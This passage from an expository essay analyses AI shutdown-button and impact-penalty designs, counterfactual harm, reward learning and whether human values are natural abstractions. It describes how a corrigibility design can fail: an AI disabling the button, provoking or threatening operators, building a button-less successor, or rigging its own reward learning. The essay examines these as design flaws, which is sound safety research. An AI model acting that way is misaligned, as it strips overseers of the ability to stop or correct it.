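| Stepwise inaction | The world if the AI had skipped its last action | The AI doesn't clean up after itself |

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) illustrates the second problem with a vase on a conveyor belt. The AI gets a reward for taking the vase off before it falls and breaks. In the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as an impact, and the AI puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward. A stepwise baseline removes the incentive to put the vase back but creates another problem. If an AI opens the front door to go shopping, wind may knock over a vase indoors. The AI receives the penalty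 for this when it opens the door, and closing the door behind it doesn't reduce that penalty.

*Low impact agency* (2023) adds a baseline in which the AI does not act from now on. These baselines can differ enormously. A cleaning robot that does nothing is harmless, but an AI that does nothing while driving on a motorway will crash. Lindner and colleagues also distinguish an AI that does nothing from one that nobody ever deployed, since an idle AI's presence can still affect people. Wentworth and Lorell face a similar problem with their default action. If the default is to do nothing, the shutdown subagent may accept it and veto everything else.

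Designers can remove much of the ambiguity by specifying what replaces the AI. In another of Armstrong and O'Rourke's methods, the concert robot's reward depends on whether a guest would have had a wristband if the robot had always asked for ID. This default is a complete set of instructions, so its meaning can vary much less between two world models than the meaning of "doing nothing" can. For driving, Lindner and colleagues suggest having experts write a safe policy, but this takes time and isn't always possible.

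Even a precise default leaves open how people respond. Suppose an AI has run a warehouse for a year, and we ask what the warehouse would be like if the AI had sent no commands that year. The staff would have noticed on the first morning and might have hired more people, bought another system or closed the building. The AI can easily find out what happens when it skips one action, but it has no data about a year without commands. The stepwise baseline is better in this respect, although it still requires predicting delayed effects.

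Many environments are also so sensitive that any action changes the details of all later events. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of test environments of this kind, therefore compares distributions of outcomes rather than single states, and leaves open which baseline is best for training. An AI that predicts very accurately will predict that even moving around changes the weather. If the penalty counts such changes, the AI will either do nothing or, if the penalty's weight λ is small, accept real damage too.

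One remedy is to measure the distance with coarse features that ignore such details. But Lindner and colleagues point out that an advanced AI may change its own features to predict better, and the designers would then lose control over how coarse those features are. Natural abstractions would help if they provided coarse features that the AI keeps. However, even a coarse feature such as "a hurricane occurred" can depend on tiny disturbances.

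It is also hard to tell whether an advanced AI is inactive. We can tell whether a simple robot is off by checking its power supply or its command log. Carey and Everitt note that switching off an AI may achieve nothing if it has passed its work to other systems, and may be dangerous if it runs an electricity network. Checking one place can't establish that an AI has no influence, just as it can't establish that a message has no readers.

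### A harmed person

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action. Each outcome the person might have had under the default counts for how much better it is than the actual outcome, or for zero if it is no better. The harm is the average of these amounts, weighted by each outcome's probability given everything that happened.

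For example, suppose half of untreated patients die of a disease. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%. Let the default be no treatment, and let recovery be worth 1 and death 0. The expected harm is then 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2, because half of the patients Treatment 2 kills would have recovered untreated.

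We can't infer this difference from recovery rates, which are consistent with an expected harm anywhere from 0 to 0.2 for either treatment. Richens and colleagues use this gap to argue that safe AI needs counterfactuals. They prove that if an AI's objective depends only on actions, circumstances and outcomes, then under mild conditions on what the user wants, some change in the environment will make the AI choose needlessly harmful actions, even if it retrains afterwards. The proof constructs environments that have identical outcome statistics but different amounts of harm, and that can't be told apart using any objective of this kind.

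The theorem is a good reason to include harm in an AI's objective, but it weakens the transfer premise, because two AIs that agree on every recovery rate could still disagree about harm, just as models A and C differ on the patient who died. If the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper bound on the harm. This is cautious, but the bound is 0.2 for both treatments, so the AI could no longer use harm to tell them apart.

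An injury leaves traces in many places, but harm also depends on what would have happened otherwise, which leaves none. For example, an autopsy might show that treatment 2 killed a patient, but not whether that patient was among the half who would have recovered untreated.

Harm also depends on the default action, which someone has to specify. If Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, she normally hasn't harmed him, because the default is no gift. But if Alice works in a shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, so she harms him by keeping them. The physical event can be the same in both cases, but the default differs because it depends on what Alice owes Bob.

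Even with a default, one causal model can support two answers about whether someone was harmed. Suppose Alice steals one of Bob's two dollars, and this prevents Eve from stealing both. Bob would have had nothing if Alice had left him alone, so the total harm is zero. But if we hold fixed that Eve stole nothing, Alice's theft cost Bob a dollar, and most people would say Alice harmed him. Suppose instead that Alice shoots a prisoner to save him from death by torture. The causal model is the same with different labels, but here the total harm, which is again zero, seems to be the right measure. Richens and colleagues conclude that "did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer until we say which kind of harm we mean.

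Other definitions require similar choices. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default level of utility, which someone also has to choose. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to an AI's internal model, so refining that model can change what counts as harm.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, raise a different objection, using three options for tuberculosis. They rank the outcomes from 1, death, to 6, a cure without side effects:

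| Option | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 (chance 1/6) or 4 (chance 5/6) |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 (chance 1/2) or 5 (chance 1/2) |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 (chance 5/6) or 6 (chance 1/6) |

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. If designers keep replacing the default with an option that helps at least as many people as it harms, they can end up back at the original default.

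This objection applies to counting people, but not to weighing harm by its size. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility. If designers change the default only when expected benefit exceeds expected harm, every change raises expected utility, so they can never return to an earlier default. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare expected utilities directly. A randomised trial can estimate these, and they don't depend on what would have happened to each individual, so refinement should change them less. But this comparison rates treatments 1 and 2 as equally good, which the counterfactual definition was meant to avoid.

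### The case for using only physical variables

A defender of physical variables could argue that designers don't need to define harm, because a working button lets people stop an AI that causes it. This argument has a lot in its favour. Designers build the button and the random device themselves, so they can add copies and test what each value does. Each variable has only two values, which makes it easier to translate into a refined model. Indifference methods also work without anyone understanding the rest of the AI's reward, and the indifference doesn't depend on the AI being weaker than its operators.

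Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their AI would not particularly care if its actions killed the button's operators as a side effect. The AI also has no reason to maintain the button. Even the shutdown subagent would not veto removing it, because that subagent plans as if the button will be down whatever happens.

Carey and Everitt give three conditions that guarantee that a person does at least as well as some neutral level on average. The AI must shut down whenever the person asks. It must ensure that they ask whenever they would expect, given what they know, to be better off with the AI shut down. And it must remain possible to shut the AI down without leaving the person worse off than the neutral level, which prevents the AI from making itself indispensable. The first condition doesn't refer to the person's values, though it does need a definition of shutdown. The other two depend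 on the person's utility function. If designers knew that function, they could have the AI maximise it directly and would have much less need for a shutdown button.

Penalties for large or irreversible effects could partly replace these conditions without requiring a full account of what people value. But Lindner and colleagues argue that such penalties still need some notion of which effects are bad, since an AI's impact can also be neutral or good. Other designs use people's preferences as the counterfactual variable instead of the position of a button.

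Designers could also add more physical safeguards, such as making the AI stop unless two operators enter codes every hour. The codes would be evidence that somebody entered them, but not that the operators understood what the AI was doing or felt free to refuse.

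## Human preferences as a counterfactual variable

Two operators may enter their codes every hour even though neither wants the AI to keep running. Because what people do can differ from what they want, some designs use people's preferences as the counterfactual variable. An AI might pursue the goal a person would have chosen if the AI had not interfered, or prepare for both the case where people want it stopped and the case where they don't. The AI then has to represent a preference, keep track of it as it refines its world model, and work out what would follow if the preference were different.

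### Learning a goal without steering the lesson

Armstrong and colleagues study agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. In their main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Success is worth 10 to a child with the banker's goal but 1 to one with the doctor's goal, so the child would prefer to hear "banker".

A learning process gives the probability of each reward function after any complete history of actions and observations. It is unriggable if the agent's average reward function, weighted by these probabilities, is expected to come out the same whatever the agent does. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment fix the probabilities of the reward functions, so that the agent's actions only affect how much it finds out. The child's learning can be of either kind or neither, depending on what the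 child believes about the parents:

| Parents' answers | Kind of learning |
|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable, and therefore unriggable |
| Each answer is an independent coin flip | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Riggable |

In the second case, the child has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either parent and can't improve those odds. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent determines the career. In the third case, the child picks a goal. Even if asking the mother lost the child a point under both goals, the child would still ask her and get a total of 9 instead of 1.

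An agent can manipulate even an unriggable process. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards so that it gets one when its opponent wins instead. The process is unriggable because the agent is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

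Uninfluenceability is safer, but it depends on the world model. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has the same average reward functions as some uninfluenceable one, given a large enough set of possible environments. For the parents who answer independently, the construction assigns a goal to each pair of answers. If both would say "banker", the goal is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's. If they would disagree, the goal is half of each reward. The averages are correct, but these mixtures are implausible descriptions of what the parents want. So even if an agent's goal depends only on facts about the world, those can be the wrong facts.

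Armstrong and colleagues also show how to use a counterfactual to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If an agent's goal is whatever someone writes in an envelope during the next hour, the agent can write the message itself. If its goal is what someone would have written if nobody had turned the agent on, it gains nothing by forging a message.

The method's test took place in a small simulated world with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on each side. The counterfactual agent's goal was what the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the standard agent avoided asking, remained officially undecided and took the money. It expected 4.9 points but earned −0.1 by the correct goal. The counterfactual agent fetched the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

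The simulation had a built-in definition of "ask the mother". Armstrong and colleagues note that a real agent would need definitions of "asking" and "parent", and they leave those definitions to others. The envelope is even harder, because the agent has to predict both a world without itself and what a person in that world would want.

### Scoring a recommender against users' original opinions

A similar design is meant to stop a recommender system from changing users' opinions to get more clicks. The system chooses posts by predicting what users would have clicked on if their opinions had stayed the same.

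Suppose a recommender shows five posts in sequence, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. The user clicks on any post about cats with probability 0.5 and on a first post about pandas with probability 0.4. Clicking on a panda post makes the user like pandas so much that they click on all the remaining panda posts. Five panda posts then get an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks, against about 0.97 for five cat posts. If the user kept their original opinions, the panda posts would get only about 0.66 clicks, so the redesigned system shows cats.

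The design removes a motive for changing people's opinions, but the system may still change them as a side effect. The design also relies on a counterfactual that may be impossible to estimate from the data. Suppose a game company chooses each new player's first opponent, who wins with either a longsword or an expensive mace. The weapons are equally good, but players who lose to the mace learn to use one and also come to overrate maces. The system has to predict what a player would buy after learning to use a mace but keeping their original opinion of it, but there may be no such player.

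Two models fit the data equally well. In one, a player's opinion determines what they buy, so the system predicts no extra sales from the mace and has no reason to show it. In the other, a player's skill determines what they buy, so the system predicts that the player will buy a mace whatever their opinion and keeps choosing opponents with maces, as it would without the redesign. The transfer premise fails here even though both models contain the player's opinion and agree on its value.

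More data could help if some players learn to use the mace without overrating it. But such players may be unusual in other ways. One might be an artist who ignores a weapon's strength and buys the mace for its looks, and the system would then treat everyone like the artist. This problem arises because a person's opinion shares causes with nearly everything else about them. Armstrong's random event avoids it because the event shares no causes with the rest of the model.

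### Varying whether people want the AI stopped

*Stop button*, a forum post by tailcalled, applies a counterfactual to the people who might press a shutdown button. Let V be the AI's ordinary goal, and let B be the goal that someone presses the button and the AI shuts down as a result. The AI maximises the sum of V in the case where nobody ever tries to press the button and B in the case where somebody does.

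Wentworth and Lorell's subagents, by contrast, treat the position of the button itself as fixed, so neither has a reason to keep the button working. In tailcalled's design, an AI that locked the button away would do badly on the second term, because people would want to stop it but be unable to. The AI also gains nothing from changing what people want, since each term fixes that regardless of what the AI does. To train such an AI, tailcalled would use simulations in which people either come to want it stopped or never do, however it behaves.

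In the discussion of *Stop button*, a critic objected that the AI would want to know which kind of simulation it was in and could find out by provoking people. If it threatened them and they left the button alone, it could infer that their wishes were being held fixed and safely pursue V. Tailcalled replied that training would not reward threats, because nothing the AI does in the simulations affects people's wishes. People who want to press a button within reach will press it, so the AI's best way to learn their wishes is to keep the button accessible and watch.

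The critic still objected that a capable AI would learn from other parts of its training that people respond to threats and that it is useful to investigate anything strange. In the real world, it would then find that people's wishes do depend on its behaviour, which never happened in the simulations.

The exchange led to a better version, in which the AI assumes that a random process independent of its actions determines people's wishes at every moment. Provoking people then seems pointless to the AI, since it assumes this can't affect whether they want it stopped. The critic considered this progress but pointed out that the assumption is false. Someone could win money from the AI by betting that people would want to stop it as soon as it acted frighteningly, because the AI would expect its behaviour to make no difference. Tailcalled answered that designers would choose the false assumption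 deliberately, to give people control over the outcome.

This reply seems to address provocation as a strategy, but the resulting AI badly mispredicts how people react to it. Tailcalled also accepts that the design doesn't stop the AI from building a second AI with no button. *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* describes a related approach that rewards an AI for a causal connection between people's decisions and what happens, instead of for particular outcomes.

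The designers also have to specify whose wishes count. If one person anywhere is enough, the condition will always be met, because somebody will always want the AI stopped. If only people nearby count, the designers have to specify what the AI does when nobody is nearby. Even with a single named operator, "wants the AI stopped" could refer to several different variables.

### Four meanings of "what people want"

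Imagine a town deciding whether to let a factory expand beside its river. We could mean any of four things by the residents' preferences:

- The things they care about, such as the river, their jobs and their children's health.
- Their ranking of those things, including how much pollution they would accept for how many jobs.
- What they would say if someone asked them.
- What is good, whether or not any resident wants it.

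Wentworth's main claim is that the things people care about are probably natural abstractions. In one discussion, he put the probability that both this and the natural abstraction hypothesis are true at 85% or more. He is unsure whether people's values, including the ranking, form a natural abstraction, partly because values differ so much between cultures.

These differences are stronger evidence against a shared ranking than against shared concepts. Two residents can argue about whether the river matters more than the jobs only if both have the concepts of a river and a job. A world model could therefore contain everything the residents care about without determining what they would choose.

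Human values seem to pass one quick test for a natural abstraction, which is whether people can understand it from a few examples without a formal definition. But people can also easily imagine a ranked voting system that meets every fairness condition on a short list by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no such system can exist. Similarly, the residents' combined ranking is easy to talk about, but there may be no single correct way to construct it.

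What people say is the easiest of the four to define, because speech leaves traces in recordings and listeners' memories. But it can be a poor guide to what they want. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth doubts that people who name kale salad as their favourite food enjoy it most, and suspects they are trying to make a good impression. People also leave out conditions that seem too obvious to state. Someone who asks an AI for a rare material doesn't think to add that the AI must not cover the Earth in solar panels to power the process. An AI that optimised for what people said they wanted would also have a motive to influence what they said.

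### What a person's variables point to

Wentworth's claim about what people care about answers what he calls the pointers problem. *The Pointers Problem* illustrates it with an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, the pictures don't show a genocide in a distant country, so the person ranks this world as highly as a peaceful one. If a few pictures from other worlds show news reports of mass graves, the person ranks those worlds low, and the AI may conclude that the person wants mass killings to stay out of the news.

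The AI has learned the person's estimate of how good a world is, whereas the person cares about the world itself. But the person's values are defined over latent variables in their own world model, and some of those variables may not correspond to anything real. For example, someone may sincerely want ghosts to be happy. An AI that adopts this person's model will make bad predictions, but one that uses a better model may have no variable for the happiness of ghosts, which would leave the person's values partly undefined.

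This is the same problem as de Blanc's ontological crisis, except that the outdated ontology belongs to the human. Designers can't choose how people think the way they can choose how to build an AI's first world model. On AXRP, Wentworth notes that the world consisted of quantum fields long before anybody modeled it that way, so human values can't be about quantum fields.

Natural abstractions would solve part of the problem. The concept of a tree refers to a pattern that occurs in many places, and an alien could notice that examining one tree provides information about others. If a variable that humans use is redundant in this way, an AI that explains the pattern will have a successor to that variable, so "the trees by the river" can keep its meaning when the model is refined. The concept of a ghost refers to no such pattern, though an AI could still model people's belief in ghosts.

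A ranking is also less firmly fixed than the things it ranks. *Locating values in the space of possibilities*, a philosophical paper, is about how far we can separate what an agent cares about from how it divides up the possibilities. Suppose a resident has always ranked "a clean river" first, and then learns that a river can be free of chemicals but too warm for fish. The one variable is now two, chemical purity and a temperature fish can live in, and the old ranking doesn't determine which of them now ranks first. The resident would have to think about it, and might answer differently depending on who explained the distinction.

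### Two readings of "natural"

The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis distinguishes two readings of the claim that human values are a natural abstraction. On the first, many alien civilisations would arrive at our values on their own, and an AI's own preferences would easily come to match them. On the second, anyone trying to understand human civilisation will need a concept of what humans value. Ruthenis illustrates the difference with shapes. Nearly every civilisation will think of a sphere, but only one that has met us will have a concept of the human body's shape.

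Ruthenis thinks that the first reading is false and the second is probably mostly true. The second is enough for a counterfactual instruction, because the AI only has to know which variable the instruction refers to, whatever its own goals are. Ruthenis adds that human minds are messy, so there may be several valid answers to what one person values, and several ways to combine many people's answers. An AI that gains from one of these answers or combinations could choose it without making a factual mistake.

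The second reading also makes the concept depend on which people the AI studies. A learner that had observed only medieval Europeans would probably form a different concept of human values. If an AI changes how people live, it changes the data this concept summarises, whereas no agent can change what temperature is by heating a room.

### The dispute over "good"

One could avoid some of these problems by defining the variable as what is good. In the November 2025 post *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, Wentworth argues that human values and goodness are different concepts, based on how people use the words and where the concepts come from. For example, the residents may all want the factory and still wonder whether expanding it would be right.

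The researcher known as davidad makes the most optimistic case. In *Dialogue*, an exchange about whether there is a natural abstraction of good, davidad holds that the leading language models changed suddenly somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and that they have now grasped what it means to be good and no longer merely mirror human values. Davidad used to believe that strategic and moral ability could develop separately, and took the game-playing system AlphaZero as strong evidence for this, but now finds the behaviour of recent models more likely if the two go together. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* reports the practical conclusion that some models are already aligned enough that their further reflection and improvement will probably benefit everyone.

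*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* draws a more cautious conclusion from similar models. Claude Opus 3 may be genuinely good, but its concept of goodness might match ours only because it learned from human data under particular conditions. The two concepts could then agree in nearly all ordinary cases but diverge when an AI optimises hard for one of them, just as a classifier that recognises apples can be made to label one a toaster. The post leaves open which view is right, but raises a concern about handing control to AIs on the assumption that goodness is a natural abstraction.

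The commenters were divided too. One, who generally favours natural abstractions, guessed that "good" is not one, though it might be for a learner that has to predict people. Another suggested that our moral instincts are adaptations to living in large groups of mostly unrelated primates, so an intelligent species organised like ants might have no equivalent. A third objected that instincts are not concepts, since people understand complete selfishness and complete selflessness without being either completely selfish or completely selfless. This seems right, so an evolutionary account of our motives doesn't settle whether other minds would form the concept of "good".

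Both davidad's view and the cautious view predict good behaviour in ordinary conversation, so observing it doesn't help us choose between them. It would be more informative to search for cases where a model badly misjudges what is good, as researchers do with image classifiers. We could also study how models represent value internally. People use "good" for deeds, meals and sentences, but they distinguish these kinds of value. Cho and Leshinskaya (2026) suspected that language models conflate them, partly because training after the initial learning from text doesn't necessarily separate them. They tested this by probing models' behaviour and internal activations. A model that did conflate them could agree with us about most good deeds and still judge a cruel act too favourably because someone described it well.

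Seeming good is a natural abstraction, even if goodness is one too. People rate an AI's answers by how good they seem, so when raters are mistaken, their ratings don't distinguish good answers from ones that only seem good. An AI that learned to seem good would have learned something real and stable that would carry over well into later world models.

### What choices reveal

We can compare preferences with temperature more precisely by treating a person's choices as the observables. Suppose an operator either wants the AI stopped or wants it to continue, with equal probability, and each choice we observe matches this preference 90% of the time. After one choice, 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remains. Under the translation theorem, a refined model could still leave up to 2 × 0.47 = 0.94 bits of uncertainty about the preference, even if its latent variables explain the choices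 perfectly. This bound is nearly worthless because a yes-or-no variable has at most 1 bit of uncertainty.

More choices help a great deal if their errors are independent:

| Number of choices | Uncertainty left if errors are independent | Uncertainty left if all share one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 2 | 0.26 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 3 | 0.14 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 5 | 0.04 bits | 0.47 bits |

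With two batches of five independent choices as the observables, the theorem's bound falls to about 0.09 bits. But people's errors are often not independent. If the AI's wording makes stopping sound reckless in every question, it may push all the answers in the same direction. In the last column, this happens to one operator in ten, and a thousand answers would leave as much doubt as one.

The theorem then protects the wrong variable, namely how the operator responds to this wording. The answers have this response in common, and each one determines it completely, so any refined model that explains the answers must contain it. The response differs from the operator's preference 10% of the time, and nothing in the answers would show when. If the AI controls the wording, it also has some control over which variable refined models must contain.

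Designers can respond by having a device outside the AI's control randomly choose the wording, the order of the options and the person who asks. Many of the errors then become independent, and a few questions are enough. Designers could also compare what the operator says with what the operator does when acting requires a sacrifice. These methods work well for errors that come from the questions, but nobody can randomise an operator's upbringing or the beliefs the operator brings to every question.

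Such beliefs also stop a preference from mediating between choices. Suppose the operator wants the AI stopped but, in one case out of ten, wrongly believes all week that stopping it would cut the power to a hospital. Even if we know the preference, we can infer from Monday's choice whether the operator has the belief, and therefore what the operator will choose on Tuesday. The mediation error is 0.47 bits. Habits have the same effect, since people who let the AI run yesterday may let it run today without reconsidering.

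To make the choices independent, we would have to know the operator's beliefs and habits as well as the preference. A refined model may well contain all of these and predict the choices perfectly, but we would still need a rule for separating what the operator wants from the rest. Temperature doesn't have this problem, because two chunks of a gas at equilibrium share almost nothing besides temperature.

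*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives an example of how prior knowledge helps with the division. If Ben chooses anchovies and an AI already knows that he hates them, it has evidence that he chose them by mistake. But this only works when the AI already knows how Ben values something, and there will always be outcomes he has never shown any attitude towards, including new technologies and new kinds of catastrophe. The AI has to extrapolate in these cases, and a safety design may depend most on those extrapolations.

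### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

Knowing everything about someone's behaviour would not be enough to determine what they want. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann analysed this problem by modelling a person as a reward function, which represents what they want, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. For example, an operator who always leaves an AI running might want it to run and choose actions that achieve this. They might also want it stopped but always do the opposite of what would help, or they might want nothing and act from habit.

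Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simple theories does not rule out the last two explanations, although we would normally reject them as far-fetched. The perverse planner is hardly more complicated than the rational one, because we only have to reverse a sign in both the planner and the reward. Explanations of this kind are almost as short as the shortest possible description of the behaviour. A realistic account is probably longer, because it needs extra information to list a person's biases and separate them from what the person wants.

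Experiments on people can't fix this, because the proof already assumes we know how a person would act in every situation. The result is a serious problem for the persistence premise, since pressure toward accurate prediction and simplicity should lead capable learners to shared variables. An AI could refine its model of the operator until it predicted every action, and neither pressure would give it a reason to keep our distinction between what the operator wants and the operator's mistakes.

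*The Pointers Problem* gives a related reason that applies even to perfectly rational people. Someone may care about the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect, so two people could act identically in every situation they can influence and still want different things.

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that we need further assumptions, such as which kinds of behaviour count as mistakes. A defender of natural abstractions can answer that people already share many of these assumptions. We agree that someone who puts salt in their coffee has probably confused it with sugar, and a language model can learn this from what people write, so current models quite likely interpret everyday behaviour roughly as we do. But they agree with us because they have learned our conventions, and that agreement is weakest where people disagree about what counts as a mistake.

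*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* offers another reply, in which the brain treats the reward signals it receives as evidence about what the person values. On this account, a person's values are real to the extent that we can describe these signals more briefly by supposing that one consistent set of values produced them. Harry Potter is real in a similar sense. There is no such boy, but anyone who wants to predict or summarise the books needs the concept of him.

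This is promising because reward signals are a separate source of data, so an observer would not have to infer a person's wants and mistakes from actions alone. If the signals have a short description, different learners might find the same one. The post acknowledges that whether a person's reward signals compress this way is an empirical question, and they might not. It also assumes that the signals are evidence of values, which someone who regrets a craving might dispute.

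### Changing a preference

To evaluate a counterfactual such as "if the operators had wanted the AI stopped", an AI has to decide what made them want this. They could have read a report of a dangerous fault, seen the AI injure somebody, or taken a drug that made them anxious. The preference is the same in each case, but the consequences differ. Operators who read the report would probably warn other users, those who saw the injury would call an ambulance, and those who took the drug might change their minds by evening. The preference therefore violates the abstract invariance condition, just as total cholesterol does.

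Some of these causes may not change what the operators value at all. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* separates three kinds of change:

- A change in values, as when ageing or having a child gives someone lastingly different reward signals.
- A change in beliefs about one's values. People who think they want power may find that they are too squeamish to hurt others for it, and realise that they always were.
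- Bad data, as when a drug produces a rush of reward. The post compares this to half of a television screen turning blue, which we put down to a broken television and not to anything in the programme.

We again use the shorter description. If it accounts for the signals before and after with one set of values, the person has only learned something. If it needs two sets, their values have changed.

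This works well in clear cases, but commenters found others that are hard to classify. A rat that lacks salt starts seeking a taste it used to avoid. We can say it now values salt, or that it always valued a balanced body. Someone who moves to a new community may gradually adopt its politics and later be unsure whether to endorse the change. Another commenter pointed out that some people who take a drug say they love it and don't regard the experience as bad data. A longer record might settle the rat's case, but it is less likely to settle the others, where the disagreement is partly about which changes a person should accept.

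In 2024 Micah Carroll and colleagues studied AI systems whose actions can change the human preferences they are supposed to satisfy. They warned that standard training methods assume fixed preferences and can therefore reward an AI for making people easier to please. They compared eight ways of defining success when preferences change. Designers could, for example, use the preferences a person starts with, has at each moment, ends up with, or would have developed without the AI. All eight either risked encouraging undesirable influence or made the AI too cautious.

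Original preferences are the hardest for an AI to manipulate, but an AI that follows them would hold people to views they have outgrown. A student who hated mathematics until a good AI tutor helped them love it would still get lessons designed for someone who hates it. The preferences a person would have developed without the AI seem like a fair compromise, but the AI has very little data about what happens without it, as in the warehouse example.

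For a shutdown button, designers may be able to avoid most of these difficulties by replacing the preference with one of its causes. They can't randomize what operators want, but they can use a device to randomize which operators receive a true report about a fault. Reading the report is a physical event that leaves traces, and the designers can observe what people do afterwards. An AI could then plan for the case where the operators have read the report, without having to decide what it means for a person to want something else.
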